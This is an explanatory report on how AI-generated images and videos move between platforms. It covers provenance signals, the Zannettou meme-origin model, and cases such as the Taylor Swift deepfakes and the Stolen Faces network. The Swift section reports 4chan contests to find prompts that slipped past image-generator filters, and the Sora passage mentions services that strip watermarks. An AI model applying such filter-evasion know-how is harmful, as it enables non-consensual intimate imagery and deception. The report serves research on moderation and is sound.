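# How synthetic media spreads across platforms and escapes single-platform moderation

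## What happens to an image or video when it is posted and then reposted elsewhere?

Synthetic media are images, video or audio that AI has generated or substantially altered. People make them with tools such as Google's Gemini or OpenAI's ChatGPT and post them on social media platforms such as TikTok, X, Instagram and YouTube. Much of it, such as a video of a dragon over Paris, deceives no one. A deepfake is synthetic media that resembles real or plausible people, places or events and that a viewer could take for authentic. Each platform moderates its own content, using staff and software to decide which posts to keep, label or remove. Anyone who can watch a video can usually save it and post it on another platform, where the company must decide how to handle the file without seeing its history.

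The British charity Full Fact (2026) reports in *What's the harm?* that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything it checks. Fact-checkers choose which claims to examine, so this figure doesn't measure how much of it people see. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring that in *Drowning in AI Slop*. In late August 2026 they searched Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", examined 400 of the resulting posts by hand, and judged 43 (11%) to be deepfakes. Other search words would have given a different figure, but this material is not rare, at least on newsworthy topics.

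### From the generator to the first post

For a small experiment, the same researchers asked ten AI tools on 21 September 2026 to generate a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down the street. Gemini's video came with several marks of its origin.

A visible logo or caption is part of the picture, so it stays in reposted copies until somebody crops it out or paints over it. But a logo alone doesn't prove that a video is AI-generated. When a clip with the logo of Veo, Google's video generator, circulated in June 2025, the fact-checking group Annie Lab (2025) warned that people can add the logo to any video. Many synthetic posts also have no visible label. Of the 141 AI-generated or 3D-rendered posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues identified, only 31 had any visible disclosure in the frame, and in 14 of those it was just a small Gemini sign in the corner, which viewers may miss.

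The Gemini file also held provenance metadata, information stored alongside the picture that records how the file was made. The main industry standard for this metadata is C2PA, which users see as Content Credentials. It adds a cryptographic signature so that a reader can check who issued the record and whether anyone has tampered with it. Software that saves a new version of the file can leave all of this out.

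Google's SynthID is an invisible watermark, a signal hidden in the pixels or sound that a matching detector can read but a viewer cannot perceive. Watermarks withstand more alteration than metadata does, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), though forgers can also add a watermark to media where it does not belong.

A platform might also use a perceptual hash, which is stored outside the file. Software computes this short fingerprint from an image or video, and it stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the file. The platform or a shared organization keeps a list of these fingerprints. A match shows that an upload resembles a file on the list, but it indicates whether AI was involved only if whoever made the list recorded that.

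*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) represents a media item as x = (p, r, c), where p is the payload that anyone can observe (the pixels and sound), r is the records attached to the item or recoverable from it, and c is the context available to the person reviewing it. The logo and the watermark's signal are in p, the metadata is in r, and the account name, caption and platform's own label are in c.

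When somebody posts the Gemini clip on YouTube, the platform transcodes it, meaning that it resizes and recompresses the file. This changes the video only slightly, but *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) notes that platforms that re-encode uploads may not preserve provenance metadata.

YouTube also gives the post an identifier and opens a record under it in its database. The record's layout, which Google publishes for software developers, includes the video's upload status, privacy setting, view count, whether other websites may embed it, and a yes-or-no field named containsSyntheticMedia, which the uploader can use to disclose realistic altered or synthetic content. Under YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, creators must disclose photorealistic AI material, and YouTube may also apply a label itself when the clip comes from its own AI tools, contains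 C2PA metadata or is flagged by an internal detection system. In the September test, YouTube, Instagram, TikTok and X all labelled the Gemini video automatically.

The other platforms also store labels outside the video file. Rijsbosch and colleagues could tell which posts had labels without opening any videos, by reading the data that Instagram and TikTok supply with each post and the page code of X and YouTube. Outsiders have a limited view of these entries. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found fields that suggest AI detection in the data platforms send to an ordinary browser, but not in the data the same platforms offer researchers through official channels.

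### The copy

Some platforms make it easier than others to save a post and repost it elsewhere. In the September test, Instagram offered downloads of its short videos, TikTok of everything, and X of images only. The researchers had to download their YouTube files through the uploader's side of the service, where an ordinary viewer would more likely record the screen. The downloaded files had lost most of their original provenance signals, except those that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools can read. A file can lose this information even before any platform gets involved. Mantzarlis (2025), in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, found that just saving an AI video to his laptop and then uploading it to a different platform stripped out the metadata that many services rely on.

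The person who now has a copy of the clip posts it on X. X transcodes it again, assigns its own identifier, and creates a new record with no views and no label. The YouTube label does not carry over because it was never in the file. Viewers' complaints, a moderator's ruling, and the name of the account that first posted the clip do not carry over either. Jia and colleagues observe that two people can see the same pixels and assess them differently when only one of them can check the history, and X is in the same position as the person who cannot check it.

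X may still recognise a reposted file as AI-generated using its own methods, which it does not disclose. If it does, it will label the file "Made with AI", whereas TikTok uses "AI-generated" and Facebook and Instagram often use "AI info", according to Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026). But platforms often reach different decisions about the same file. Instagram and X automatically labelled the video that Rijsbosch and colleagues had made with OpenAI's tools, while TikTok and YouTube did not. Those test files came straight from the generator, and a copy saved from another platform without its metadata gives detection software less information.

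TikTok has partly fixed this. In May, TikTok (2024) announced that it would attach Content Credentials to its content and keep them on downloaded files, so that other platforms could label the material automatically. By September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that TikTok was doing this fairly consistently for posts it had labelled, and was the only one of the four platforms that did. In the notation above, TikTok copies part of c into r. Whether the label reappears elsewhere depends on the metadata surviving the repost and on the receiving platform checking for it.

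### Links, re-uploads, recordings and remixes

Links and embeds are the easiest form of reposting to moderate because they don't copy the file. A link points to the original video, and an embedded player streams it from the platform that hosts it. If that platform removes the video, every link and embedded player stops working immediately. The platform's label can also appear wherever the video is embedded. Vimeo, a video-hosting service, shows its AI label inside the embedded player on other websites unless the creator has turned off the display of the video's title.

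A re-upload creates a separate copy, so nothing that later happens to the original affects it. The label is usually the first thing lost. In July 2025, a TikTok creator posted a video of "Titan", a giant dog, and labelled it as AI-generated. Miller (2025), in *Fact Check*, found reposts and lower-resolution copies that lacked the label and presented the dog as real. Another clip showed a car bursting into flames during a firecracker celebration. Annie Lab, in *False* (2026), traced it to a user of Douyin, a Chinese video app, who had posted it on 23 February 2026 with a notice that it was AI-generated. On X and Instagram it drew thousands of likes and shares, and some commenters earnestly questioned the safety of the custom.

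A label inside the frame can survive reposting, but the caption on the new post may contradict it. A fake clip of Kai Trump, the US president's granddaughter, moved from TikTok to X in April 2026. Payne (2026), in *Fact Check*, found "AI-generated" still legible in the bottom-left corner of the X copy, but the text of the X post presented her supposed remarks as family news.

Taking a screenshot or screen recording creates a new file from what is on the display, without the original's metadata. The image or video is resized and compressed again, and a screenshot of a video keeps only a single frame. If a platform's label was on the screen and the person did not crop it out, the label becomes part of the new picture.

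The idea that a file has one history fits edited remixes least well. In January 2025, a Facebook video claimed to show the fires then burning in Los Angeles. PolitiFact, in *This video of LA fires is mostly AI-generated*, found that only one of its five scenes did. The others were traced to the TikTok account of a self-described AI artist and to footage of football fans celebrating in Algeria. People had shared the Algerian footage the previous autumn as the aftermath of an Israeli bombing in Beirut. Such a video is hard to label because it combines synthetic scenes, real footage from the wrong country, and a genuine scene of the fires. According to YouTube's help pages, the platform carries over a Content Credentials disclosure when the credentials indicate that AI made the entire video, so a compilation with one genuine scene would not qualify.

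### What a platform can act on

Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published policies of 40 popular platforms in *Governance of AI-Generated Content* and found that just over two-thirds explicitly address AI-generated content. The platforms' measures fall into six groups: applying existing content rules to it, labelling it, adding restrictions specific to AI, limiting the money it can earn, putting safeguards on the platform's own AI tools, and giving users information and controls. When a platform finds a deepfake, the measures that matter most for that post are removal, labelling, demotion and suspension of the account.

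These moderation measures all act on the platform's own records. Removal takes down the post under its identifier, along with any links and embeds that depend on it. A label is an entry that the platform's own app or website displays as text. Demotion makes the platform's recommendation system show the post to fewer people, but doesn't affect other companies' feeds. Suspension closes an account on one service, and its owner can still open one on another. Financial penalties are also limited to the platform. For example, YouTube can suspend creators who persistently fail to disclose synthetic content from its Partner Programme, through which they earn money on YouTube.

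Just before the April 2025 election, a TikTok account posted a video in which Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, appeared to announce that the government would phase out older cars. The maker had added false audio to a real address about tariffs. DFRLab, a research group that investigates online disinformation, traced the video's spread in *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025). The post had a creator-applied AI label, and the name of the audio tool was visible in the frame. The post got more than two million views before it was removed, and the account has since been suspended. DFRLab also found eighteen posts with the video on X, two of which had about 2.4 million and 1.5 million views. X put a "manipulated media" label on only the first of these two, though both carried corrections written by users. A TikTok creator with almost 200,000 followers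 repeated the claims to the camera, without the footage, and got almost four million views. Watermarks and fingerprints could not have detected that video, because it did not contain a copy of the original file.

A platform may also miss copies on its own service. TikTok writes in *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content* that when it identifies misleading video or audio spreading elsewhere online, it tries to catch similar versions automatically to keep them from spreading on TikTok. But when DFRLab published its account of the Carney video, four posts with different versions of it were still on TikTok.

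## Do fakes start on fringe sites and move to the large platforms?

In a common account of how harmful images spread, anonymous users make them on a fringe platform, a smaller and lightly moderated site or channel such as the message board 4chan or some groups on the messaging app Telegram. Other people then repost them on X, Facebook and Instagram, where most of the public first sees them. If this were the usual route, the large platforms could prepare for new fakes by watching a handful of small sites.

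This account is hard to check partly because "origin" can mean where somebody made a file, where they first posted it, or where it first found a large audience. Investigators usually look for the earliest copy, but that shows only that the fake had been posted by that date. Somebody may have deleted an older copy or shared it in a private group, and 4chan deletes its threads after about a week. Investigators also tend to pick fakes that are already famous, so their cases are good evidence of where famous fakes came from but not of how many others never left the site where they began. To measure that, researchers have to collect every copy they can find on several sites, including the copies that nobody noticed.

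### Counting copies on four sites

Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues (2018), in *On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities*, did this for memes, the images that people copy, alter and repost as jokes or slogans. They collected 160 million images from 2.6 billion posts made between July 2016 and July 2017 on Twitter (now X), Reddit, Gab and 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board (/pol/). Gab is a small social network that attracted people banned from other platforms.

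They first computed a 64-bit perceptual hash, or fingerprint, of every image. The number of bits that differ between two fingerprints measures how different the images are.

Next they grouped the images from three communities they regarded as fringe: /pol/, Gab and The_Donald, a Reddit forum for supporters of Donald Trump. Several images within eight bits of one another formed a cluster. They generally left out images with fewer than five such neighbours, which excluded between 63% and 69% of the images from each community. The researchers attributed this to one-off pictures, such as photographs of random people taken from social media. The remaining images formed about 63,900 clusters.

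They then compared the most typical image in each cluster with the galleries of Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of memes. About 12,600 clusters matched an entry. Three of the researchers checked 200 of these matches by hand and judged 89% correct.

Finally, they searched all the images from the four sites for near-copies of those 12,600 typical images. This gave them a list of about 3.1 million posts, showing when and where each was posted and which meme it contained.

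### Estimating who copied whom

Posting times alone don't show who copied whom. If a picture appears on /pol/ at noon and on Twitter at one o'clock, the Twitter user may have taken it from /pol/, found it elsewhere or already had it saved. The researchers therefore estimated probabilities with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. They fitted a separate model to each cluster, with /pol/, Gab, The_Donald, Twitter and the rest of Reddit as linked processes.

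The full formula is in the doctoral thesis of the study's lead researcher, Zannettou (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Information Ecosystem Through the Lens of Multiple Web Communities*. Time runs in steps of one minute. The expected number of posts of a given meme on site *k* during step *t* is

$$r_k(t) = b_k + \sum_{j}\,\sum_{u<t} n_j(u)\; W_{j\to k}\; G_{j\to k}(t-u)$$

The term *b* is the background rate of site *k*. It covers posts by people who made the image themselves or saw it outside the five communities. The first sum runs over all five communities *j*, including *k* itself, and the second over all earlier minutes *u*. The term *n* is the number of posts of the meme on site *j* in minute *u*. The weight *W* is the average number of extra posts on site *k* that one post on site *j* produces. *G* spreads those extra posts over the following minutes, up to a limit of 12 hours.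 Zannettou also tried limits of 6, 24 and 48 hours and got similar results.

An invented example with one forum and one platform shows how this works. The platform's background rate is 0.1 posts an hour. Each forum post leads on average to 0.5 extra posts on the platform, half of them in the first hour, 30% in the second and 20% in the third. Each platform post leads to 0.4 further posts on the platform, on the same schedule. Platform posts don't lead to any forum posts.

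Suppose three people post a picture on the forum. In the following hour, the expected rate on the platform is 0.1 + (3 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.85. If one post then appears on the platform, the forum gets 88% of the credit because it accounts for 0.75 of the 0.85, and the platform's own background rate gets the other 12%.

An hour later the rate is 0.1 + (3 × 0.5 × 0.3) + (1 × 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.75. The three terms are the background, the fading effect of the forum posts and the newer effect of the first platform post. If a second post now appears on the platform, 13% of the credit goes to the background, 60% directly to the forum and 27% to the first platform post. But the forum probably caused the first post too, so it also gets 88% of that 27%. This brings the forum's share to about 84%, even though the author of the second post may never have visited the forum.

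Passing credit back in this way makes the method suitable for material that moves in several hops. An earlier version counted only the direct step from one site to the next.

### What the model found about memes

The table gives the estimates for the 12,600 clusters. The third column is the share of Twitter posts of these memes that each community caused, and the last column is efficiency, the number of posts a community caused elsewhere for every 100 of its own.

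| Community | Posts of these memes | Share of Twitter's posts it caused | Posts caused elsewhere per 100 of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| /pol/ | 1,574,045 | 3.13% | 4.4 |
| The_Donald | 81,924 | 1.18% | 46.1 |
| Gab | 44,918 | 0.16% | 9.1 |
| Rest of Reddit | 581,803 | 4.78% | 12.3 |
| Twitter | 865,885 | 90.75% | 5.0 |

Of the three fringe communities, /pol/ had the most influence by volume. Multiplying its number of posts by its efficiency gives about 69,000 posts on the other four communities, compared with about 38,000 for The_Donald. /pol/ was also the largest outside source of these memes for Reddit, The_Donald and Gab, while Reddit was the largest for Twitter.

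The order reverses when influence is measured per post. The_Donald caused 46 posts elsewhere for every 100 of its own, more than ten times the rate of /pol/. Zannettou and colleagues conclude that most memes posted on /pol/ never left it. They compare the board to natural selection because its users produce an enormous number of images and only the most successful spread to other sites.

The model attributed about 9.5% of the political meme posts on Twitter to the fringe communities, compared with about 3.6% of the other meme posts. Even for political memes, it attributed most of the posts it counted on Twitter to Twitter itself.

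Limits in the data push these estimates of fringe influence both up and down. The researchers built their clusters only from images that had appeared on /pol/, The_Donald or Gab, so they never counted memes that circulated only on Twitter. Adding those memes would shrink the fringe share of Twitter's total. The estimates also miss some fringe influence, because any influence that took longer than the time limit to show, or that passed through a site outside the model, went into a background rate. Zannettou left out Facebook because the company limited outside access to its data, and the study also lacks Instagram, YouTube and all video. An image that went from 4chan to Facebook and then to Twitter could therefore appear to have originated on Twitter.

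The Twitter data were also a 1% sample of public tweets, whereas the Reddit and /pol/ data were close to complete. This hardly affects the third column, because sampling shrinks both the posts that /pol/ caused and the total they are part of. It matters a lot for the last column, because the number of tweets per 100 posts on /pol/ would be far higher than 1.7 if researchers could see all of Twitter. The claim that /pol/ memes rarely leave the site is better supported for Reddit, where the same figure was 1.4 on nearly complete data. The ranking of The_Donald above /pol/ doesn't depend on the sampling, because the same sample covers both.

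A more basic limit is that the model assumes a constant background rate. If a televised debate prompts people to post on every site at once, their posts can look like influence from whichever site reacts first. The Hawkes process improves on comparing timestamps, but it can't show causation the way an experiment could.

Know Your Meme's editors record where each meme was first seen, which gives a cruder measure that shows the same pattern as the Twitter column. Among the entries the researchers collected, YouTube was the most common origin at 21%, followed by 4chan at 12% and Twitter at 11%, while 28% had no known origin. 4chan's share is remarkable for a single message board, but most of the other memes with a known origin started on large, ordinary sites.

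### Does any of this apply to AI images?

The study covers 2016 and 2017, years before text-to-image tools could produce photorealistic pictures. It provides a method and a set of expectations, but no data on synthetic media.

The method may also work poorly on AI images. It can follow a picture only if people repost near-copies of it, because an image without enough close neighbours never enters a cluster. Someone with an image generator can make a new picture for every post, and the researchers would set these aside as one-off images even if they all spread the same lie.

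The closest thing to a follow-up is a much smaller study, *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces* (Gaba and De Cristofaro, 2025). De Cristofaro also worked on the 2018 study. The pair looked for AI-generated images connected with /pol/ between April and July 2024, focusing on threads tagged "memetic warfare general", where users swap AI images and advice on making them.

They gathered 900 images, ran them through a publicly available AI-image detector and kept the 100 that scored above 0.85. They then sorted the 66 unique images among these by hand into overlapping categories. Recognisable people appeared in 69.7% of them, racist elements in 28.8%, antisemitic content in 28.8% and Nazi imagery in 9.1%.

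These percentages describe only a few dozen pictures, but the way the researchers collected the images is a bigger problem than the small number. Over 800 of the 900 images came from an X account that reposts material from 4chan, and only about 100 came from 4chan itself. The sample therefore consists mainly of images that someone had already chosen to repost on a large platform, so it can't be used to estimate how many stayed on 4chan.

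The detector is another weakness. Gaba and De Cristofaro dropped an earlier detection method because it mistook screenshots for AI images, and they report no error rate for its replacement. The cut-off of 0.85 excludes any AI image that the detector scored lower, and it may include some images that AI did not make.

The researchers compared the fingerprints of images from X with those of images from 4chan and found similar images on both sites, which they took as a sign that AI images were circulating across the two. But they don't report how many images matched or which were posted first, so the comparison can't show which way the images moved. The study does confirm that people on /pol/ make and discuss AI images, and that at least one account on X exists to show them to a wider audience.

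### The Taylor Swift images

The best-documented case of fakes moving from fringe sites to a large platform involves sexually explicit AI images of the singer Taylor Swift, which spread widely on X on 24 January 2024. The images were non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images, real or synthetic, shared without the subject's consent.

Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, traced the Taylor Swift deepfakes from 4chan in early January to Telegram and then to X. According to Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says*, its researchers found that 4chan users had held daily contests for weeks to find words that would get past the filters of popular image generators, including Microsoft Designer and OpenAI's DALL-E, so they could make sexual pictures of famous women.

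Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* says that reporters at the news site 404 Media separately found the same images in a Telegram group devoted to abusive pictures of women, where they had been posted a day before they spread on X. Members of the group later joked that the attention might get it shut down.

The images reached a larger audience on X, though reports disagree on the number. NBC New York's *AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift went viral on X* gives more than 27 million views and 260,000 likes in 19 hours, after which X suspended the account that had posted them. The Verge, as quoted by Platformer, reported more than 45 million views and 24,000 reposts for one post by a verified user, which X removed after about 17 hours. The two reports may have counted different posts or checked at different times. X can also count several views from the same person,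 so neither figure is the number of people who saw the images.

Other accounts had already reposted the images before that post was removed, new ones appeared, and in some regions X featured the phrase "Taylor Swift AI" among its trending topics. X then blocked searches for the singer's name for a few days, according to CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge*. By then the images had also reached Reddit and Facebook, according to PinkNews' *Fans fight back as ‘disgusting’ Taylor Swift deepfake images shared online* (2024), and Meta, which owns Facebook, said it was removing them and acting against the accounts responsible. Reality Defender, which makes deepfake detection software, also saw some of the images reach Facebook.

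The images probably originated on 4chan, but this isn't certain. When the story broke, NBC's reporters called the source unclear and noted that the pictures carried the visible mark of a long-running website for fake nude images of celebrities. Such a mark shows that someone wanted to credit the site or that the images passed through it, but not who made them. Graphika's later report is better evidence because its analysts found the contest threads as well as the pictures. The New York Times' *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024) still said that the images "probably originated" there, which is appropriately cautious because the conclusion rests on the earliest copy anyone found.

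The case fits the fringe account better than any other in this section, but two details complicate it. First, the people on 4chan and Telegram used a mainstream tool, a free Microsoft product that would produce the images once they had found the right words. Second, the images flooded X about three weeks after the first known copies appeared on 4chan and a day after they appeared in the Telegram group. A Hawkes model of the three sites with a 12-hour limit would probably have attributed the first post on X to X's own background rate, unless somebody had reposted the images on the other sites in the hours just before.

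The threads on 4chan also held many images that never became news. Graphika's analyst Cristina López G. said that Swift was not the public figure the 4chan community targeted most. Other targets included Billie Eilish, Ariana Grande and Emma Watson, and users were still asking for new Swift images on 30 January. Nobody has published a count of how many of these images left the board. Still, the pattern of many images with an occasional one spreading extremely widely resembles what Zannettou and colleagues had found for memes.

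### Fakes that start on the large platforms

Later the same year, other fake images of Swift started on a large platform rather than a hidden forum. On 18 August 2024 Donald Trump, then a candidate for president, and others circulated AI-generated pictures that appeared to show Swift and her fans endorsing him. DFRLab's *Fake it off* (2024) reports that satirical accounts on X had posted them first. Reposting removed the context that marked the pictures as jokes, so people who saw them on a candidate's account had no reason to read them as satire.

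OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 made it much easier for fakes to start on a well-known commercial app. OpenAI released it at the end of September 2025 together with a phone app, where people made short clips from written instructions and scrolled through a feed of other people's clips. During October, users saved these clips and posted them on TikTok, X and Instagram, often without an AI label. OpenAI had put a moving logo on downloaded videos, but within about a week websites were offering to remove it. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close the Sora app, but closing it did not remove the copies on other platforms.

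In several cases from 2025 and 2026, fact-checkers traced a fake back to a large platform. The earliest known copies of the fake Carney announcement, the fake Kai Trump clip and the burning car were all on TikTok or Douyin. These cases are not a representative sample, because fact-checkers can search TikTok more easily than a closed Telegram group. But they show that a fake doesn't need to start on a fringe platform.

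### The Stolen Faces network

*Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026), published in November 2026 by researchers at McGill University, describes an operation that posted its deepfakes straight to the large platforms. The network had at least 293 accounts, 257 on TikTok and 36 on Instagram. Between 7 August and 4 November they posted 3,201 videos, which drew 22.1 million plays. The network grew from three active accounts posting two videos a day to 157 accounts posting 108 a day.

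The videos look like ordinary influencers talking to the camera. On 17 June 2026 an American creator, Ashley Hetherington, posted a four-minute TikTok about dating as a Christian woman. On 25 October an Instagram account called Raven posted a video in which Hetherington seemed to discuss Canadian job losses, US tariffs and a referendum in Alberta. The operators had taken the first 21 seconds of her TikTok, given her an AI voice and redrawn her lips to match it. They then looped the clip forwards and backwards to fill 200 seconds.

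The researchers checked this by comparing the two videos frame by frame. On a scale where 1 is a perfect pixel match, the hair scored 0.90 and the eyes 0.84, but the mouth only 0.61. Another account made six videos from a single clip of the creator Andrei Jikh, each with a different script. In one he says that Canada's economy is collapsing, and in another that Canada is building a future beyond the United States.

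Hetherington's real video moved from TikTok to Instagram, and the fake was made along the way. A search for earlier copies of the fake would have found nothing older than Raven's post. Comparing images could lead back only to the real video of a woman talking about dating.

The falsehoods spread through many different videos rather than copies of one file. In the most-played story, Carney cancelled $8 billion in American defence contracts in response to a 48-hour ultimatum from President Trump. Neither event happened. The story appeared in 161 videos on 129 accounts and drew 5.1 million plays, nearly a quarter of the network's total. A method that tracks copies of a picture would count many of these videos as unrelated, because the operators could have different people tell the same story. The researchers found the network through repeated formats, titles, captions and typing errors, which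 connected accounts that shared no footage.

Direct posting worked partly because the videos were rarely identified as AI. TikTok had put an AI label on only 4% of the videos built on real creators' footage, and the operators disclosed the use of AI on none of them. The researchers think the real footage probably keeps the videos from being flagged as AI, according to CityNews' *Network of deepfake videos spreading 'politically divisive' falsehoods in Canada* (2026). Most viewers also seem to have missed that the videos were fake. Only 6.3% of commenters called a video inauthentic or propaganda, and one in ten addressed the narrator as a real person, to thank them, praise them or tell them to check their facts. Some viewers may have noticed the fake without commenting, so the 6.3% is a poor estimate of how many viewers noticed.

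The network's operators are unknown. The accounts went quiet during the night in East and Southeast Asia, and some had Chinese-language settings or a registration in China. Steel treats this as the only lead on the operators' country. The accounts argued both sides of the trade dispute between Canada and the United States and had no visible way of making money. The researchers suggest the operators may have been building audiences for later use, testing a tool or service, or working for someone who wanted to influence Canadians.

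All the accounts were still active on 11 November, the day before the report came out. On 13 November TikTok said it had taken down accounts associated with the network, according to CTV News' *TikTok says it has taken down deepfake videos spreading trade falsehoods* (2026). TikTok could not remove the 36 accounts on Instagram.

The same research centre had already reported two other networks aimed at Canadians in 2026. In April, it reported 20 YouTube channels that pushed secession to Albertans, and in June, 340 Facebook pages that earned money from AI-generated fake news. Both networks also operated openly on large platforms. Posting on 4chan first adds work without any benefit for someone who wants an audience and whose posts a large platform wouldn't remove immediately.

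### Which parts of the fringe account hold

The cases suggest that where a fake starts depends on the type of material, although there are too few of them to prove it. Fringe platforms matter most for images that the large platforms forbid outright and that people want to make together, such as sexual pictures of celebrities. Groups making these images need a place to share prompts and results without losing their accounts. Platformer noted in 2024 that researchers had repeatedly seen campaigns take shape on Telegram before they spread on X. People who make political falsehoods and invented spectacles don't need that protection and can start on TikTok, YouTube or X, as they did in the evidence from 2025 and 2026.

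In every case, the fakes reached a large audience on the large platforms, wherever they started. One post on X drew more views in less than a day than the Stolen Faces network drew plays in three months, even by the lower of the two published counts. Watching 4chan and Telegram could give the large platforms early warning of some sexual deepfakes. In the Swift case, they would have had about three weeks' warning from the first known copies on 4chan and a day's warning from the copies in the Telegram group. Watching those sites would have given no warning of the Stolen Faces videos.

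Nobody can say how common each route is. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the 2018 study, this time with synthetic media, but they no longer have the data. Zannettou and colleagues used Twitter's free public stream and two archives, Pushshift for Reddit and 4plebs for 4chan. Twitter ended free access in 2023, and Reddit cut off Pushshift's access to its data the same year. When Gaba and De Cristofaro tried to collect images automatically in 2024, 4plebs blocked their software, and X's defences against bots kept them from gathering the text of posts along with the pictures. They had about 100 images from 4chan, in data that De Cristofaro and another researcher supplied, while the earlier team had taken 4.3 million from 4plebs.

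Closed Telegram groups were never open to this kind of counting, and Facebook was already out of reach for Zannettou. The 2018 method handles still images, but much of the synthetic media of 2026 is video with an AI voice. Bekavac and Mayer also found that the data platforms offer to researchers lack the fields that suggest AI detection, so outsiders can't pull a list of the posts a platform has classified as likely AI-made.

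Without such data, researchers can't estimate what share of the AI images on X appeared somewhere else first, how long they usually take to get there, or how many fakes on 4chan and Telegram never spread beyond those sites. When X takes down a post, outsiders also lose the copy, the time it was posted and its place in the sequence of reposts, so the fakes that platforms remove fastest are among the hardest to trace. X may still hold those records, but each platform has records only of its own posts.

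## What happens when only one platform acts?

When one platform removes, labels or demotes a fake, the copies on other platforms stay up. The action can still change how far those copies spread. People who can no longer find a post in one place may look for it in another, or upload it again in protest. But if fewer people see the post to begin with, fewer will save it or link to it, and it may spread less everywhere.

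Researchers have found signs of both effects. Their evidence comes mostly from ordinary political misinformation, conspiracy videos, and people and forums that platforms banned between 2016 and 2021. None of the researchers tracked a deepfake across platforms, so applying their results to synthetic media takes some inference.

### Tweets that Twitter blocked

Around the 2020 US presidential election, Twitter labelled many of Donald Trump's tweets and blocked a few. Sanderson, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Twitter flagged Donald Trump’s tweets with election misinformation*, followed the same messages on Facebook, Instagram and Reddit. They started with the 1,149 political tweets Trump posted between 1 November 2020 and 8 January 2021, when Twitter suspended his account.

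Twitter left 830 of these tweets alone. It labeled 303 with a link to more information and asked people to add their own comment before sharing them. It blocked the other 16. Users had to click through a warning to read a blocked tweet and could not like it, reply to it or retweet it. The researchers also counted a tweet as blocked if Twitter made Trump delete it.

They then searched the other three platforms for public posts that linked to a tweet or repeated its words. On Facebook and Instagram, the search covered text inside images, so it also found screenshots. For each group of tweets, they calculated the average number of such posts over the following 24 hours.

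On Twitter, the block stopped retweets within about an hour. On the other platforms, people posted the blocked messages more often than the labelled or untouched ones. On Facebook, the blocked messages also appeared on pages with more followers and drew more reactions. On Reddit, they appeared in forums with over five times as many subscribers. On Instagram, however, people reacted to the blocked messages least.

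The 16 blocked tweets might have been the ones people copied to Facebook most even if Twitter hadn't blocked them, so their spread there doesn't show that blocking a tweet pushes it onto other platforms. Twitter blocked the tweets that broke its rules most seriously, and a president's most extreme claims probably attract attention whatever Twitter does with them. The Twitter data support this explanation, because these tweets were already gaining retweets faster than the other two groups in the first hour, before the block had usually taken effect.

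This is a selection effect, and Sanderson and colleagues say that their data can't separate it from an effect of the block itself. Separating the two would have required Twitter to block some rule-breaking tweets at random and leave similar ones alone. The labels have the same problem, since labelled tweets spread further on Twitter than unlabelled ones but might have spread further still without the label. With only 16 blocked tweets, one or two exceptional ones could also have shifted the averages. The Facebook and Instagram data covered mainly pages with more than 50,000 followers, so they leave out most of what ordinary users posted.

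The better-supported finding is that Twitter's block did not stop Trump's messages from reaching large audiences elsewhere. This should hold for synthetic media too, because it requires only that people can copy posts and that each platform moderates separately. A block has not been proven to increase spread elsewhere. Even if Twitter's block did so for Trump, the effect may not apply to synthetic media, because a president's words are news and an anonymous fake has no comparable group of people waiting to repeat it.

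### YouTube videos on Twitter and Reddit

People mostly share YouTube videos by linking to them, so researchers can trace the videos through links on other platforms. La Gatta, Luceri and colleagues (2023), in *The Interconnected Nature of Online Harm and Moderation*, searched 600 million tweets about the 2020 election for links to videos that YouTube had moderated. Twitter users had shared these videos extensively, and those who did tended to endorse extreme and conspiratorial ideas. Twitter eventually suspended some of these users, but they did not appear to belong to state-backed campaigns.

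One company's decision about a video did not stop people from promoting it on another company's service. But they were sharing links to YouTube rather than re-uploading the videos, so each link stopped working if YouTube deleted the video.

People can also link to a host that moderates less, such as BitChute, a video site that accepts much of what YouTube removes. *Characterizing YouTube and BitChute Content and Mobilizers During U.S. Election Fraud Discussions* (2022) compares links to the two sites in tweets about election fraud and finds that BitChute played a small role relative to YouTube. This suggests that few people followed the material to the smaller site, but it also means YouTube still hosted plenty of it.

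The best evidence that one platform can reduce sharing on others comes from YouTube's decision to stop recommending some videos without removing them. On 25 January 2019, YouTube announced that it would no longer recommend videos that might misinform people in harmful ways. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues, 2021) measured how often people linked to such videos on Twitter and Reddit in the four months before the announcement and the four months after.

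YouTube doesn't publish a list of the videos it demoted, so Buntain and colleagues had to guess which they were. They used 6,752 videos that a classifier had marked as conspiracy content and 40,764 videos from 69 politically extreme channels. Other researchers had already shown that YouTube was recommending both kinds less. The extreme channels' share of recommendations fell from 7.8% in early February 2019 to 0.4% in the second half of the month. Buntain and colleagues added about 86,000 videos from 80 channels that often made conspiracy videos, and used about 790,000 videos from mainstream news channels for comparison.

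The table gives the change in each group's share of all the YouTube links that people posted on the two platforms.

| Videos | Twitter | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy videos | −21% | −41% |
| Politically extreme channels | −5% | −19% |
| All videos from 80 conspiracy channels | +29% | +5% |
| Mainstream news channels | +46% | +19% |

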